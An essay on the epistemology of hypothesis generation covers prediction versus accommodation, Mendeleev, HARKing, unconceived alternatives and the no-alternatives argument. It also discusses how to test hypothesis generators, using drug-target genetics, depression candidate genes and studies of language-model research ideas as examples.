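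Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a reliable way of predicting tosses of a fair coin, and everyone else guesses. A guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of calling ten tosses correctly. After ten correct calls, the probability that the caller has a reliable method is about 50%, and after twenty it is 99.9%. Reciting tosses after seeing them gives no evidence of a reliable method.

The philosopher Marc Lange changes the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Now the person who only watched seems as trustworthy about the hundredth toss as the person who predicted all 99. Anyone can see the pattern, so we no longer need a successful prediction to show that there is one.

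The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". In his view, the extra support comes from the other reasons people usually have for a hypothesis they propose before seeing the data. A lucky guess made before seeing the data would be no better supported than one made afterward. Keynes and Maher disagree less than they seem to, because both think a prediction can be a sign that the way someone arrived at a hypothesis supports it. A consequentialist who gives extra credit for predictions has therefore already treated a hypothesis's origin as relevant to its support.

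### Mendeleev's missing elements

Philosophers often illustrate the power of prediction with Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight, saw that similar properties recurred, and left gaps for undiscovered elements. Chemists later found three that matched his descriptions, gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. Maher argues that chemists grew much more confident about the third element after the first two were discovered. He reasons that the table already covered 62 elements, so two more would hardly have mattered unless successful predictions carried extra weight.

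*Prediction and the Periodic Table* (Scerri and Worrall 2001) finds little support for this story. Mendeleev shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had much the same table but had predicted no new elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among known elements and mentions no new ones. Scerri and Worrall also argue that the later accommodation of argon, an unreactive gas that Mendeleev had not foreseen, did at least as much for the table as any prediction.

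Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium without knowing that Mendeleev had predicted it. He might just as easily have found it before Mendeleev published. Scerri and Worrall find it bizarre to suppose that gallium would then have supported the periodic table much less, since Mendeleev did not need gallium to construct the table.

The historian Stephen Brush found that scientists gave predictions no special weight in other episodes he studied, but he thought Mendeleev's case was an exception. A medal citation is also weak evidence of what chemists in general believed. Scerri and Worrall themselves quote William Crookes, a prominent chemist who regarded the third element as an important test. He wrote in 1877 that chemists should await it with "anxious interest" because of the light it would throw on the theory.

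The most useful part of Scerri and Worrall's paper may be its list of Mendeleev's failed predictions. He predicted several elements that do not exist, including two lighter than hydrogen. One of these, "newtonium", was supposed to make up the ether and have an atomic weight of 0.17. He expected gallium's melting point to fall between those of aluminium and indium, but it melts at about 30°C. Scerri and Worrall think perhaps most of his predictions failed, depending on how one counts them. The popular story leaves these failures out, but if Maher is right that successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method, the failures have to count as evidence too.

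Scientists disagree about how much weight to give predictions. Schindler asked 214 natural scientists and 278 social scientists whether a theory is better supported by new phenomena it correctly predicted or by known phenomena it explained. Among the natural scientists, 54.7% chose new predictions, compared with 36.4% of the social scientists, who more often said that the two count equally. The respondents were volunteers, and the question did not specify whether anyone had adjusted the theory to fit the known phenomena, so they may have had different cases in mind.

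### Hypotheses formed after seeing the results

Researchers often look through their data, notice a pattern and then write as if they had set out to test it. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this *HARKing*, for "hypothesising after the results are known". An early example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on prediction, is a study described in 1959 that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and weaning, with later traits such as nail-biting.

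Suppose researchers test 20 such experiences separately and none has any effect. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 64%, and the researchers could present that result as their hypothesis.

How much damage this does depends on what they claim:

- If they claim that weaning affects nail-biting, the weaning result still multiplies the odds by 16. But the idea came from a list of 20 with perhaps a 1% hit rate, so the probability is 14%. A reader who thinks that a good theory suggested it, and so assumes a hit rate of 10%, will put it at 64%.
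- If they claim that at least one of the 20 experiences has an effect, a positive result somewhere is very weak evidence. It has a 64% chance of occurring if none has an effect and about 92% if one does, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.4.
- If they analysed a single hypothesis in 20 independent ways and report only that one analysis worked, the false-positive rate for that hypothesis really is 64%. The result multiplies the odds by at most 1.6, and a hypothesis that started at 10% ends at no more than 15%.

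Defenders of forming hypotheses after seeing the data point out that the data and the hypothesis are the same whichever came first. Science would also lose a great deal if researchers could learn only the answers to questions they had already thought to ask. During the 1919 eclipse, for instance, one set of photographs seemed to contradict general relativity. Astronomers concluded that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror, and they set those photographs aside. They formed that hypothesis because of the unwelcome result. Mayo argues that the evidence for it was still good, but other philosophers question this.

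Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that researchers who had no hypothesis when they collected their data had no motive to make the data fit one. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and more than 40 other French scientists reported seeing its effects. N-rays do not exist, and at least some of these scientists probably deceived themselves because they expected to see the effects. Dellsén accepts that predictions may have other advantages. A researcher without a hypothesis may still want a publishable result, and so have a motive to run 20 analyses.

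Critics object mainly to scientists who pretend to have predicted data they had already gathered. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss such a scientist and quote the philosopher Michael Gardner's view that lying about this is akin to fabricating results. Mayo's objection applies even to honest researchers. If a search would probably have turned up some correlation by chance, finding one is not a severe test of it.

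These positions are largely compatible. The order of events matters less than how many hypotheses and analyses the researchers tried, and readers need to know that number to judge the result. Disclosing it, or testing the hypothesis again on new data, removes most of the objection. A false hypothesis picked out of the first data set has only a 5% chance of passing a properly planned second test.

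### The best of a bad lot

A hypothesis can be false because any one of many others is true, including some that nobody has thought of. But all these calculations treat "the hypothesis is false" as a single alternative.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this point against inference to the best explanation. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which he co-wrote, observes that people can choose only among the explanations they have come up with. To conclude that the best of these is true, they must also assume that the true explanation is likely to be one of them, since otherwise they may have picked the best of a bad lot.

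The same problem arises for tests. An astronomer in the 1890s, for example, might consider two explanations for the irregularity in Mercury's orbit (the probabilities here are invented). The astronomer gives a probability of 0.5 to Asaph Hall's proposal that gravity does not quite follow an inverse-square law, gives 0.3 to Le Verrier's unseen planet, Vulcan, and sensibly keeps 0.2 for some other explanation. Observers then search for Vulcan during an eclipse and report no planet. This result has a probability of 0.9 if Hall is right, since observers occasionally mistake a star for a planet, and 0.1 if Vulcan exists.

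The probability that Hall is right is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × *L*) = 0.45 / (0.48 + 0.2*L*),

where *L* is the probability of the result if the explanation is something else. The astronomer can't calculate *L*, because "something else" makes no definite predictions. If *L* is 0, Hall's explanation ends at 0.94, and if *L* is 1, it ends at 0.66. The test does show that Hall's explanation is now 15 times as probable as Vulcan, whatever *L* is. It leaves open how probable Hall's explanation is overall.

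The true explanation was general relativity, which nobody had yet conceived. It does not require Vulcan either, so *L* was really 0.9, and Hall's false explanation ends with a probability of 0.68. More eclipses would have counted further against Vulcan, but Hall's explanation and general relativity would have passed equally well, so their odds would have stayed at 0.5 to 0.2. The probability of Hall's explanation could never have risen above 0.71. Repeated testing can make up for a poor hit rate only if the tests would give different results for the true explanation and the false one. Nobody can deliberately design such a test without some idea of the true explanation.

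### Alternatives nobody has conceived

How much probability to reserve for "something else" depends on how often scientists have overlooked the right answer. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had without thinking of another that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists adopted. For example, the observations available in 1750 supported general relativity just as well as Newton's theory of gravity. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position, especially in fundamental theory.

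Scientific realists, who think there is good reason to believe successful theories are at least roughly true, have several replies. Chakravartty (2007) argues that Stanford's problem needs no separate answer, because a good reply to the older argument from past scientific failures would also answer it. His own reply is to believe only selected parts of a theory. Physicists gave up the ether, for example, but kept much of Fresnel's account of how waves of light combine. If the parts that matter usually survive, an unconceived successor is less of a threat to realism. But those parts are hard to recognise beforehand. Realists often choose the parts that produced successful new predictions, but their opponents reply that some entirely false claims, including some of Kepler's early ones, also produced such predictions.

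Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford against the charge that his argument adds nothing. Magnus argues that unconceived alternatives explain why theories fail, while a list of past failures shows only that they do. Lyons, in *A Historically Informed Modus Ponens Against Scientific Realism*, thinks Stanford's argument in its present form does not threaten realism, and tries to repair the argument.

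Other philosophers defend inference to the best explanation itself. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, denies that the justification for believing an explanation comes from comparing it with rivals. But the astronomer's calculation depends on rivals whether or not anyone makes the comparison, because the result favours Hall only to the extent that it would be less likely if he were wrong. Another reply is that the bad lot threatens every kind of inference, not just this one. That may be true, but it doesn't solve the problem. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, concludes that the most influential attempts to dismiss the objection fail, and that defenders should revise the rule of inference instead.

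Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, proposes a revision under which people may infer the best explanation only after they have justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, which usually happens late in an inquiry. The revision would have stopped the astronomer from accepting Hall's explanation too soon. It gives less protection against overlooking general relativity, which was not easily available to anyone in the 1890s.

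### The no-alternatives argument

If unconceived alternatives weaken the case for a theory, failing to find any after a long search might strengthen it. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that it can. The paper is concerned with theories such as string theory, which physicists trust to some degree although they cannot yet test its distinctive predictions.

According to the proof, scientists' failure to find alternatives to a theory raises the probability that the theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. The failure is more likely if few alternatives exist, and if few exist, the theory is more likely to be adequate. The proof assumes that the failure bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of how difficult the problem is. It works even for someone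 who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as that person isn't certain of it. The conclusion concerns adequacy and not truth, because anyone can invent endless theories that make identical predictions.

Scientists may also fail to find an alternative because the problem is too hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and there are equally likely to be few or many alternatives. The table gives invented figures for the chance that scientists would find no alternative in each case.

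| | Few alternatives | Many alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hard problem | 0.95 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate if there are few alternatives and a 20% chance if there are many. Before the search, its chance is 50%. After the search fails, the probability that there are few alternatives rises from 50% to 61%, and the theory's chance rises to 56%. But the probability that the problem is hard also rises to 61%. In this example, the failure supports the idea that the problem was too hard for the scientists more strongly than it supports their theory. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and accept that their theorem does not show how strong the support is.

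The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen objects that the proof begs the question, because it can't convince empiricists unless they already accept that something other than empirical evidence can confirm a theory. Tushar Menon objects that the support is significant only if the initial probabilities for the number of alternatives are implausible. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required probabilities are plausible in a field that has been successful.

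Einstein found an alternative to the *Entwurf* equations about a year after concluding that there was none, which shows how badly the argument from a lack of known rivals can go wrong. Dellsén, in *Realism and the absence of rivals*, argues that how much a failure to find rivals counts as evidence depends on social and historical factors, including how the scientific community is organised. One physicist's failure over a year is much weaker evidence than the failure of a large community whose members are rewarded for finding rivals. Even so, many able people worked on gravity for two centuries after Newton without finding general relativity.

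Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of alternatives to a theory from the past of its research programme. If the programme's earlier theories often went on to predict correctly, they probably had few alternatives, and a new theory of the same kind may also have few. This method, which they offer only as a sketch, would make confidence in an untested theory depend on the programme's record.

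## Whether a way of generating hypotheses can be tested

Judging an untested theory by its research programme's record treats the programme's past success rate as evidence about the theory. In 2007 the philosopher Mehul Shah used a similar idea to answer Laudan, arguing that consequentialism rules out only some kinds of logic of discovery. A consequentialist can't accept a method that supports its hypotheses merely by producing them, but can accept one whose own support comes from how those hypotheses do in tests.

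Shah called this a methodological logic of discovery, and its methods have to be self-correcting. Suppose a chemist proposes structures for a compound based on similar compounds. If those structures keep failing their tests, the chemist can change what counts as similar and see whether the next ones do better, but each structure still has to be tested.

Shah concedes more to Laudan than McLaughlin or Nickles did, because he doesn't need to claim that the reasoning behind a hypothesis supports it. But his proposal is useful only if scientists can find out how well a method performs, which is much harder than testing a single hypothesis.

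### What a fair test needs

In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to blood thickness, while others linked blood thickness to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes. As King recounts, no publication had directly connected fish oil with the syndrome. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help treat it.

His reasoning suggests a general rule, which is to propose that A affects C whenever published work links A to B and B to C but nothing links A to C. To test this rule, researchers would have to state it fully, including which papers to search and what counts as a link. The rule would produce a great many pairs, so someone would also have to choose which ones to test. If an experienced doctor chooses, the test would evaluate the rule and the doctor together, and the result won't show how good the rule is by itself.

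The researchers would also need a comparison. If 15 of 100 hypotheses from the rule succeed, that is a good result if doctors working without it get 5, but a poor one if pairs picked at random also get 15. The people running the tests shouldn't know where each hypothesis came from, since they might try harder with the ones they expect to succeed.

Researchers testing a way of generating hypotheses must define success before they see the results. If they can choose afterwards between better blood flow, fewer attacks and patients feeling warmer, they can make almost any method look good. They must also count every hypothesis the method generates, including those too vague to test. The fish-oil hypothesis is a famous success, but researchers can't calculate a hit rate from it without knowing how many other pairs the same method would have suggested.

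### How many hypotheses a test takes

Suppose one generator has a hit rate of 10% and another has 20%, and researchers test 200 hypotheses from each. They can expect 20 successes from the first and 40 from the second, but both counts will vary by chance. The standard deviation of the difference between the counts, which measures its typical chance variation, is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 7. The expected difference of 20 is therefore about 2.8 standard deviations.

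That is just enough by the usual standards. Statisticians commonly allow a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, which requires a gap of 1.96 standard deviations. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which adds another 0.84. For hit rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of hypotheses needed from each generator is

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

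This assumes that tests always reveal whether a hypothesis is true. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the last column of the table uses the error rates from the earlier example, where 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones pass.

| Hit rates to tell apart | Needed from each, with perfect tests | Needed from each, with fallible tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | about 375 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | about 16,000 |
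| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | about 1.35 million |

Fallible tests make methods of generating hypotheses hardest to compare when hits are rare. If two methods have hit rates of 1% and 2%, then 5.75% and 6.5% of their hypotheses pass, and these shares are hard to tell apart. If every positive result were tested a second time, distinguishing the methods would take about 4,600 hypotheses from each instead of 16,000, provided that the errors in the two tests are independent.

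Breakthroughs are too rare to use for comparing hypothesis generators. Suppose one in a thousand hypotheses from one generator leads to a breakthrough, and two in a thousand from another. A laboratory that tests 100 hypotheses a year from each would need 235 years to recognise the better generator, even with perfect tests. Researchers therefore use more common outcomes, such as drug approvals or reviewers' ratings, and hope that generators that do well on these also produce more breakthroughs.

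Whether a way of generating hypotheses can be tested also depends on how much each test costs. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost. Researchers in those fields have made progress on problems that had been open for decades by using methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, and Zitnik describes the loop from an AI system's hypothesis to an experiment and back as "still often anecdotal".

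### Drug targets with genetic support

Drug development provides thousands of comparable outcomes. Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the target, so a programme usually tests the hypothesis that acting on a particular target will help people with a particular disease. About 10% of programmes that enter clinical trials end in an approved drug.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, asked whether drug programmes succeed more often when genetic studies link the target's gene to the disease. They compared 29,476 pairs of targets and diseases from a commercial database with 81,939 genetic associations and found a genetic link for 2,166 pairs (7.3%). Drugs for these pairs were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from the first human trials to the market.

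If 10% of programmes without genetic support succeed, this means about 26% of those with it do. Genetic support then multiplies the odds of success by about 3.2, which is useful but much less than the factor of 16 from a single positive result on a good test in the earlier example.

Most of the genetic links were discovered only after the drug programmes had begun, so researchers can't have used them to choose the targets. The comparison therefore shows that a genetic link is a good sign, as Nickles's idea of discoverability requires, but not that researchers who start from genetics choose better targets than those who start elsewhere. One advantage of the late discovery is that companies can't have worked harder on a target because of evidence nobody had yet.

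King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence also predicts later successes. It did for Mendelian links, which come from diseases caused by a single gene. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* still describes the effect of genetics on the odds of success as unclear when genetics is the reason for starting a programme. Testing this directly takes a long time because programmes with genetic support from the beginning have taken an average of 13 years from the genetic discovery to a first trial, and 21 years to reach approval, according to Minikel and colleagues.

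Minikel and colleagues also note that their ratio covers only targets that had already entered clinical trials, but someone choosing a target needs to know how many of the genes linked to a disease lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, they counted the genes behind Mendelian forms separately from those found in genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's DNA for variants more common in those with a disease.

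| Source of the gene | Genes | Targets of marketed drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelian forms of diabetes | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Genome-wide scans before 2020 | 217 | 1 | 0.46% |
| Genome-wide scans since 2020 | 645 | 2 | 0.31% |

A gene found in a scan is therefore unlikely to lead to a drug, even though drugs that reach trials are more likely to succeed if they have genetic support. More of these genes may yet lead to drugs, because companies have tried so few of them. Across all diseases, only 1.1% of the possible gene-disease pairs with genetic support have reached human trials.

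Newer studies mostly confirm the ratio. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* reports a ratio of 2.76 from a larger collection of genetic studies. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reanalysed the 2024 data with a different classification of diseases and got between 2.6 and 2.8. But when they replaced the commercial database with pooled public sources on drugs and trials, the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.6.

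Part of this fall is arithmetic, because the broader list of diseases in the pooled data raised the underlying success rate from 14% to 36%, and a rate of 36% can't rise more than 2.8-fold. The ranking of the sources changed too. With the commercial data, ClinVar, a database of disease-causing variants, had a ratio of 4.4 and a catalogue of genome-wide scans had 1.9. With the pooled data, ClinVar had 1.2 and the catalogue 1.6. Two research groups could therefore have disagreed about which source was better only because they looked up the drugs' success in different places.

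### Candidate genes chosen on theory

Before genome-wide scans became common, researchers looking for the genetic causes of depression chose *candidate genes* from theory, using what they knew about the brain and how antidepressants work. A gene involved in transporting serotonin, for example, was an obvious choice. *Major Depressive Disorder* reports that more than 1,500 studies examined over 200 candidate genes and produced conflicting results.

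In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 candidate genes for depression that researchers had studied at least ten times. They planned the analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants usually studied in these genes affects depression, alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood abuse. As a group, the candidate genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

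Depression runs in families for genetic reasons. In *Do depression genes exist?* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2019), Matthew Keller, the study's senior author, explains that very many variants influence it, each with a minuscule effect. Genome-wide scans can find such variants. *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete* (Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon, 2019) reports that the 44 regions most strongly linked to depression include none of the candidate genes. Results from large scans also tend to get stronger as the samples grow. The p-value for the best-supported common variant in schizophrenia fell from about 5 in 100 million with 7,000 people to less than 1 in 10³⁰ with 150,000. The evidence for candidate genes, by contrast, became less clear as studies accumulated.

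The scans succeeded partly because they used much larger samples and a stricter threshold of 5 in 100 million, the usual 5% divided by a million, and not only because they ignored theory. Duncan and colleagues note that many early scans, which were too small, also produced false positives. Border's comparison largely avoids differences in sample size and threshold because it tests the candidates and the other genes on the same data.

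Even so, 18 genes are too few to measure a hit rate. By the formula above, detecting an improvement from 10% to 20% takes about 200 hypotheses from each source, so the study could have missed a modest advantage from theory. It does rule out the large effects in the original reports, since its samples were large enough to detect them easily.

Duncan and colleagues mention some guesses that did better, including a few candidate genes for substance use that turned out to be right. Researchers had also long suspected that the gene for the D2 dopamine receptor was involved in schizophrenia, because every effective antipsychotic drug acts on that receptor. A large scan did find variants near the gene that were associated with schizophrenia, but not the variant that most candidate studies had examined. Whether this counts as a success for theory depends on whether the hypothesis was about the gene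 or the variant, so a fair test has to settle such questions beforehand.

Researchers still publish candidate-gene studies. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, describes many of these hypotheses as biologically plausible but calls it statistically unlikely that any one common variant strongly changes how exercise affects depression. Researchers chose the original 18 genes for their plausibility too.

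### Choosing experiments at random

Theory also influences which experiments scientists run, and so which facts they have when they form their next hypothesis. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021) built a computer model of this process in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*. Simulated scientists choose experiments, form theories that summarise the results, and learn from one another. Some choose experiments that might confirm or refute their theories, or settle disagreements with colleagues, while others choose at random.

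The simulated scientists who chose experiments at random ended up with the theories that best described their world. The others' theories fitted the data they had collected, but those data came from a narrower range of experiments. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, Dubova says the others developed "an illusion of progress".

*How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) gives an example of random choice. A researcher studying how well people read charts would set aside any hunches and pick the types of chart, the task and the kind of data at random.

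A simulation easily meets the requirements of a fair test. The programmers define every strategy exactly, know the truth about the simulated world, and can repeat the comparison as often as they like. But they also decide what that world is like. If only one experiment in 10,000 gave an interesting result, someone choosing 100 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and even a slightly useful theory would help a great deal. Choosing at random also requires a list of possible experiments, which someone has to draw up using existing knowledge. Even Jia and colleagues chose their random reactions within limits that chemists already knew to be sensible. Dubova herself thinks it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

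### Ideas from language models and from experts

Language models make it easier to get many hypotheses from one source, though these still need testing. New Atlas' *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts* describes a 2024 study in which Chenglei Si and colleagues had 49 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, write research ideas on seven topics. A language model produced ideas on the same topics. 79 experts rated all the ideas without knowing their source and judged the model's to be more novel than the human ones.

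According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the program in this comparison used a language model to produce 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, then removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The result therefore applies to the model and the ranking together.

A highly rated idea can also fail when someone carries it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the model had generated 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

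| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. Afterwards the experts' ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 ideas the differences could be due to chance. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the differences significant on every measure except novelty, but it exaggerates the evidence because the four or five reviews of each project are all about the same idea.

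The scores before and after the ideas were carried out were mostly only weakly correlated, so the first set of reviewers were poor at picking out the ideas that would work. This casts doubt on every study that measures a generator by ratings alone. Si and colleagues also left out one idea that proved too vague to carry out, which should count as a failure in a generator's hit rate. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the scores are not evidence about the best models of 2026.

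A much larger study also relies on ratings. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for puzzles from scientists' recent papers, without showing the models the scientists' hypotheses. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated the hypotheses that addressed their own puzzles. They gave more weight to a hypothesis's probability of being true than to its novelty. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they considered these less novel, so ratings of this kind partly measure agreement with the rater.

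Using a language model instead of scientists to judge hypotheses makes the ratings even less reliable. Bao and colleagues found that no model judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The model judges also favoured hypotheses from language models. One gave them an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9, compared with 4.36 for the scientists' hypotheses, a difference that the scientists' own ratings did not support.

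A few studies have tested AI-generated hypotheses by experiment. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, GPT-4 proposed pairs of existing drugs that might work together against breast cancer cells. In the first round, 3 of 12 pairs did better than the positive controls, which are treatments expected to work. Given these results, GPT-4 proposed four more pairs, three of which had positive synergy scores, meaning the drugs had a greater effect together than their separate effects would suggest. The two rounds used different standards of success, so the improvement from 25% to 75% may be partly an artefact. With only 12 pairs, the true hit rate in the first round could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

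*Closing the Empirical Loop* (2026) came closer to a fair test. Its AI agents recorded their hypotheses before they received data from experiments with human participants, which were run for the project. In a study of visual memory, the data partly supported two of the five hypotheses and contradicted or failed to support the other three. The agents' predictions also often failed in the other two studies. Recording the predictions in advance made these failures visible, but five hypotheses are far too few to estimate a hit rate.

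Neither experiment shows whether people would have done better. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review from March 2026, notes that comparisons between AI-generated and expert hypotheses are still limited. A positive result from GPT-4 would mean much more if the researchers had also tested drug pairs chosen by cancer specialists and pairs drawn at random from the same drugs.

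### Why rediscovering known results is weak evidence

It takes far fewer resources to test whether a generator can find an answer that scientists already have. BACON passed this kind of test with Kepler's third law, but its programmers gave it the right variables. A language model may have an even greater advantage, because its training data may include the answer. For this reason, Bao and colleagues excluded papers from a large online archive that developers routinely use to train models.

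A test can avoid this problem by using a question whose answer is unpublished. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) did this with Google's Co-Scientist. The question concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses normally need a tail to inject their DNA, but some can do it without a tail of their own, as Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) explains. Co-Scientist's main hypothesis matched what the biologists had found after years of experiments. This is good evidence that the program could answer that question, but it is a single case, and the people who chose and worded the question already knew the answer.

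A larger set of solved problems would still not be representative of open ones, because scientists were able to find and confirm an answer to every problem in the set, whereas many open problems may need data or concepts that nobody has. The wording of a test can also reveal which facts matter. Someone writing a test about Mercury's orbit today knows which facts to include, but no astronomer knew this in 1890.

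Matching a known answer can also be too strict a standard. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that the same facts often support several reasonable hypotheses, so a program may get no credit for a good idea that the original authors didn't have. They built 988 cases by removing the conclusions from finished research papers, accident reports and similar documents, then had a language model compare the hypotheses that different programs proposed. The original authors' hypotheses were entered anonymously and ranked fourth, behind those of three language models. Zhong and colleagues call the task prospective and report that the rankings agreed well with those of human experts. But nobody tested the new hypotheses, so the models may have ranked higher because their ideas were more persuasive rather than more successful.

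The number of attempts also matters. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) measured how closely AI systems' ideas matched the decisions in published papers. The average score was 0.29 for the best idea on each paper but only 0.15 for all the ideas. The best idea is easy to identify when the answer is known, but a scientist working on an open problem has to test the others too.

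### What a hit rate leaves out

A generator's hit rate may not carry over to a new field. Looking for single genes with large effects worked for Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis but failed for depression and schizophrenia, because the causes are different. Differences between fields can also be smaller. In Minikel and colleagues' study, genetic support more than doubled a drug's chance of success in 11 of 17 areas of medicine, including four where it more than tripled it, but had a smaller effect in the other six. This gives some reason to expect that genetic support would help in an eighteenth area, but not enough to predict by how much.

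Hypothesis generators also change while researchers are measuring them. It can take 21 years to find out whether a genetic discovery leads to an approved drug, and by then geneticists will be using different methods. Language models change even faster. A generator's track record is most useful when the generator, the field and the kind of hypothesis stay the same, as in a laboratory making one family of crystals, and least useful to someone trying to start a new science.

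A hit rate also counts all successes equally. Suppose one group tests 100 hypotheses and 20 are true, each worth 1 unit to the field. Another group tests 100 and only 2 are true, but each is worth 50 units. The second group has a tenth of the first group's hit rate but has produced five times the value. A group could get a hit rate close to 100% by proposing only hypotheses that everyone already expects to be true.

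In practice, research can succeed without being novel. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. The agents were reliable at checking results when they ran the code but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

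A hit rate also doesn't show how varied a generator's hypotheses are, because ten versions of one true idea would count as ten hits. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same research areas. Some kinds of hypothesis may be missing. Bao and colleagues found that language models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect is absent. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed this, none of the models did. Border's finding about the 18 genes was of this kind, and a generator could have an excellent hit rate without ever suggesting it.

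Researchers could weight each success by its importance, but they would have to judge importance themselves, often decades before the consequences were clear. Weighting also makes the test less precise. If most of the value comes from one hypothesis in a thousand, a score based on a few hundred hypotheses depends mainly on whether they happen to include a breakthrough.

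## Whether the method can check itself without circularity

The finding that drugs with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to reach the market as drugs without it is itself a hypothesis about where good hypotheses come from. Someone had to think of it, and researchers tested it by counting past successes and failures. A company that relies on it assumes that the ratio will hold for future drugs. The natural reason to trust such counts is that similar counts have been a good guide before, but that is another hypothesis, supported by the same kind of evidence.

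Each check on a method uses some method, and anyone can ask what supports that one. This creates a regress like the one Jantzen found when he asked how physicists choose their heuristics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, the answers may go on forever, return to a method already used, or stop at a method that nobody defends.

### Hume's argument

Suppose every black ball people have drawn from an urn has tasted of liquorice. They will expect the next one to taste the same. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asks what justifies expecting liquorice rather than quinine.

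David Hume argued in 1739 that nothing can justify the expectation that a pattern will continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. Pure logic can't justify the expectation, because a run of liquorice followed by quinine involves no contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because arguing that this pattern will continue since similar ones usually have assumes that past patterns are a guide to future ones, which is the point in question.

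Hume concluded that people form such expectations by habit, but he did not tell them to stop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives rules in the same book for judging causes and effects, and accepts that one careful experiment may be enough to identify a cause.

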